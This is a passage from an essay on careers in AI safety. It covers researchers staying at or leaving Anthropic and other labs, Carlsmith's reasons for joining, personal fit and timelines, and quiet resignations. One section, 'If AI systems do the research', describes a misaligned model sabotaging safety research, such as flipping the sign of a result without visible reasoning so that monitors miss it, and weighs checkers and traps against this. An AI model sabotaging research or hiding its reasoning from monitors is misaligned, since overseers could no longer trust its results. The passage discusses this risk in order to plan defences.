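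The Next Web attributed the difference between Coxon and Hubinger to their views on the argument that if Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would take its place. Coxon no longer found that a good enough reason to keep working there, and Hubinger did. George's colleague makes a similar argument in Williams's example of the weapons laboratory.

But the two men also had different jobs. Coxon was helping to train more capable models, so if he was right about the danger, his own work was adding to it. Hubinger's job is to find out what is wrong with the models. He could think that Anthropic should never have joined the race and still believe that it is safer with him there. The company has to justify building the technology, but a safety researcher there needs only a good reason to think that their own presence helps. So it is quite possible that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger was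 right to stay.

Benton described colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Axios had been talking for months to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded increasingly worried. The reporters also mentioned critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. That suspicion is understandable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but it fits Hubinger badly. A company gains little by telling investors that its chief technical problem is unsolved, and Benton pointed out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost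 ten years, since long before there was money in language models.

Many more people than these have asked for a slowdown without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Nolan reports that the signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Signing the letter was consistent with going back to work, because an employee may believe both that everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down and that one person leaving would change nothing. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially alongside more than a thousand others, so a signature is weaker evidence of how much someone would give up. The signers came from across the companies, and the total doesn't show how many were safety researchers.

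### Joining without an adequate plan

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI. He said in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that there was a double-digit probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He also thought no company had an adequate plan. The best one he could describe, after spending much of a year on it, was to "either get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us".

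He went to help write Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document setting out how Claude should behave. He raised a serious objection himself, that most of the danger probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions may not reduce it much. He replied that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he had asked for. He also thought that the content of the instructions might affect how well a system learned to follow them, and that he was unusually well suited to the task. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see how a company does it.

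Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not treat this as decisive, because one person's work can do good even at a company that does harm. The main reason for caution, given in a footnote, is that employees should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company therefore needs a specific reason to think their own work will have a different effect. Carlsmith was also wary of arguments that relied on Anthropic to do the right thing even when it would severely damage its business.

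Carlsmith considered the idea, similar to Ngo's, that people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone in their position. That would mean all the companies should stop racing, including Anthropic. He answered that some competitors plan to carry on whatever anyone else does, so it makes no sense for Anthropic to choose as if they would follow its example. This is a good answer about companies but doesn't help much with individual researchers, who may well reason alike and all end up at the same company. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, and that this could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He decided to join anyway and described himself as "mostly just biting the bullet" on that point.

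One reader said the essay was a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking the job. The reader thought Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. We can't tell from the essay alone which reader was right, but Carlsmith took some precautions that would make sense for anyone who feared deceiving himself. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could write freely about AI, except about his work there, as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself. He said he would regard losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave, and would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

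Carlsmith did accept shares in the company. A commenter on his essay objected that someone in his role should not stand to lose huge sums if he concludes that it is unsafe to train or release a model. Carlsmith had conceded some risk of this. If, as he intended, he could afford for the shares to lose their value, he could presumably have declined them, and outsiders could have verified that more easily than his plans for his own finances. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile from the research organisation Forethought, describes him as working on Claude's constitution and still writing independently.

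### Choosing a job while doubting the field

Carlsmith chose partly by asking what he would be good at. Career advisers call this personal fit, and 80,000 Hours has long told readers to treat it as a multiplier on everything else about a job. Fit can reverse the conclusions people draw from their forecasts. In the earlier example where political will was scarcer than good techniques, a percentage point gained in politics was worth nine times as much as one gained in research. Someone who accepted those numbers should still choose research if they could raise the chance of a good technique by more than nine times as much as they could raise the chance of political will. That may be true of a gifted mathematician who is poorly suited to politics, but it is much less likely to be true of a researcher who writes well and could move into policy within a year.

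Evaluation suits many people who fall between the two. They can use the same technical skills as other safety researchers, and their results are directly useful to a regulator or to a company deciding whether to release a model. Benton's work changed little when he moved from Anthropic to METR, whereas MIRI made a much larger change when it turned from research to influencing governments.

How soon someone expects dangerous AI also affects whether long training is worthwhile. Suppose a graduate can start useful work now, or spend five years on a doctorate and then be twice as productive. If dangerous AI is 9 years away, starting now gives 9 years of work and the doctorate gives the equivalent of 8. If it is 15 years away, starting now gives 15 and the doctorate gives 20. The better choice changes at 10 years. Bourgon reported an autumn 2023 poll in which MIRI's researchers gave a median of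 9 years until AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one person answering 52. Colleagues who agree about almost everything else could therefore reasonably give a student opposite advice.

Doubt about the field also makes transferable skills more valuable, as a hedge against leaving it. A researcher might be choosing between a theoretical job in which she would do 10 units of good a year and an evaluation job in which she would do 8. After three years she may lose confidence and leave the field. Theoretical work would have prepared her badly for other jobs, so she would then do only 2 units a year, compared with 6 if she had learned engineering in the evaluation job. Over ten years, theory would do more good if she stayed (100 units to 80), but evaluation would do more if she left after three (66 to 44). Evaluation is therefore the better choice if she thinks her chance of leaving is above about 48%.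 Many people who already doubt the field would put their chance higher than that, so evaluation would be the better choice for them.

High pay is a more limited hedge. Savings will help a pessimist in old age only if she is wrong about AI. In the meantime, they can make her more honest, because someone with two years' expenses in the bank can refuse to approve a release she thinks is dangerous. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to have a "Plan Z", a safe fallback for when everything else goes wrong. Shares can have the opposite effect if an employee has to stay to receive them. Coxon would have had to stay at Anthropic only two more months to receive his, and many people in his place would have waited.

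### If AI systems do the research

Both Garriga-Alonso's chain of models and Carlsmith's best available plan depend on AI systems doing much of the safety research. This could make a newcomer's work nearly worthless or much more valuable, depending on their judgement. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing the question and judging the results. If an AI system takes over the 80 hours, a person with good judgement can complete five projects in the time one used to take, while a newcomer who can only run experiments would have nothing left to contribute. But junior researchers have usually learned judgement by running experiments, so the field could end up short of people with good judgement when it needs them most.

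Somebody also has to check the results. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model could sabotage research very simply, for example by reversing the sign of a result so that a harmful method looks helpful. The model might do this without writing out any suspicious reasoning, so people who monitor its reasoning could miss it. The researcher who disagreed with him about the size of the gap thought that monitoring would still greatly limit the damage. Another participant pointed out that a model would have to reason hard to get past a well-designed system of cross-checks and traps, and that this reasoning might expose it.

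The value of one more checker depends heavily on how many there are already. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results a month, ten of them sabotaged, and each checker can examine 50 at random and always recognises sabotage. One checker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A second checker, looking at a different 50, raises the chance to 65%. With nine checkers the chance is 99.7%, so a tenth adds almost nothing if finding one case is enough to make the company stop and investigate. If nobody can recognise the sabotage, even the first checker adds nothing, and a newcomer would do more good by working out how to detect it.

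A student deciding today can't know which of these situations will exist when she finishes her training. The safest skills to learn are probably those needed to tell good research from bad, because they will be useful whether people or AI systems do the experiments. But an employer with hundreds of automated researchers may not hire many people to judge their work. Hubinger says Anthropic still relies on human review, but a company in a race has a reason to reduce it.

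### People who leave quietly

The people in these examples all explained themselves in public, but how many readers they reached had little to do with what they said. Fortune (2026) compared three resignation posts and found that Coxon's had more than 100 million views within days. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post had 6.1 million views, although Fortune called it nearly identical to Coxon's. Sharma's had about 1 million in two days. The main change in September 2026 was in how many people were paying attention, though someone who follows the news could easily conclude that safety researchers began to despair then.

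Leike's case also shows that a resignation does not always mean someone has lost faith in research. He had lost confidence in OpenAI but not in alignment, and he went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

Other people leave without giving an informative reason. VKTR's *A World in Peril* names two employees who left Anthropic in early 2026, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur. Both said only that they were leaving to "start something new", which may have been the full reason. People who do have complaints can be bound by confidentiality, as Sharma was. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, though it no longer uses or enforces them. People who leave because AI seems safe enough, or because the work has become boring, have little reason to publish a letter about it, though Garriga-Alonso did.

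A few public letters from researchers who left are weak evidence of how common any reason is. Suppose that 50 safety researchers leave their companies in a year, five explain why, and four of those five mention danger. The share of all 50 who left because of danger could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the others did, to 98%, if all of them did. Even an exact figure would omit researchers who have the same doubts but stay because they need a visa or like their colleagues, and students who considered joining the field but chose something else.
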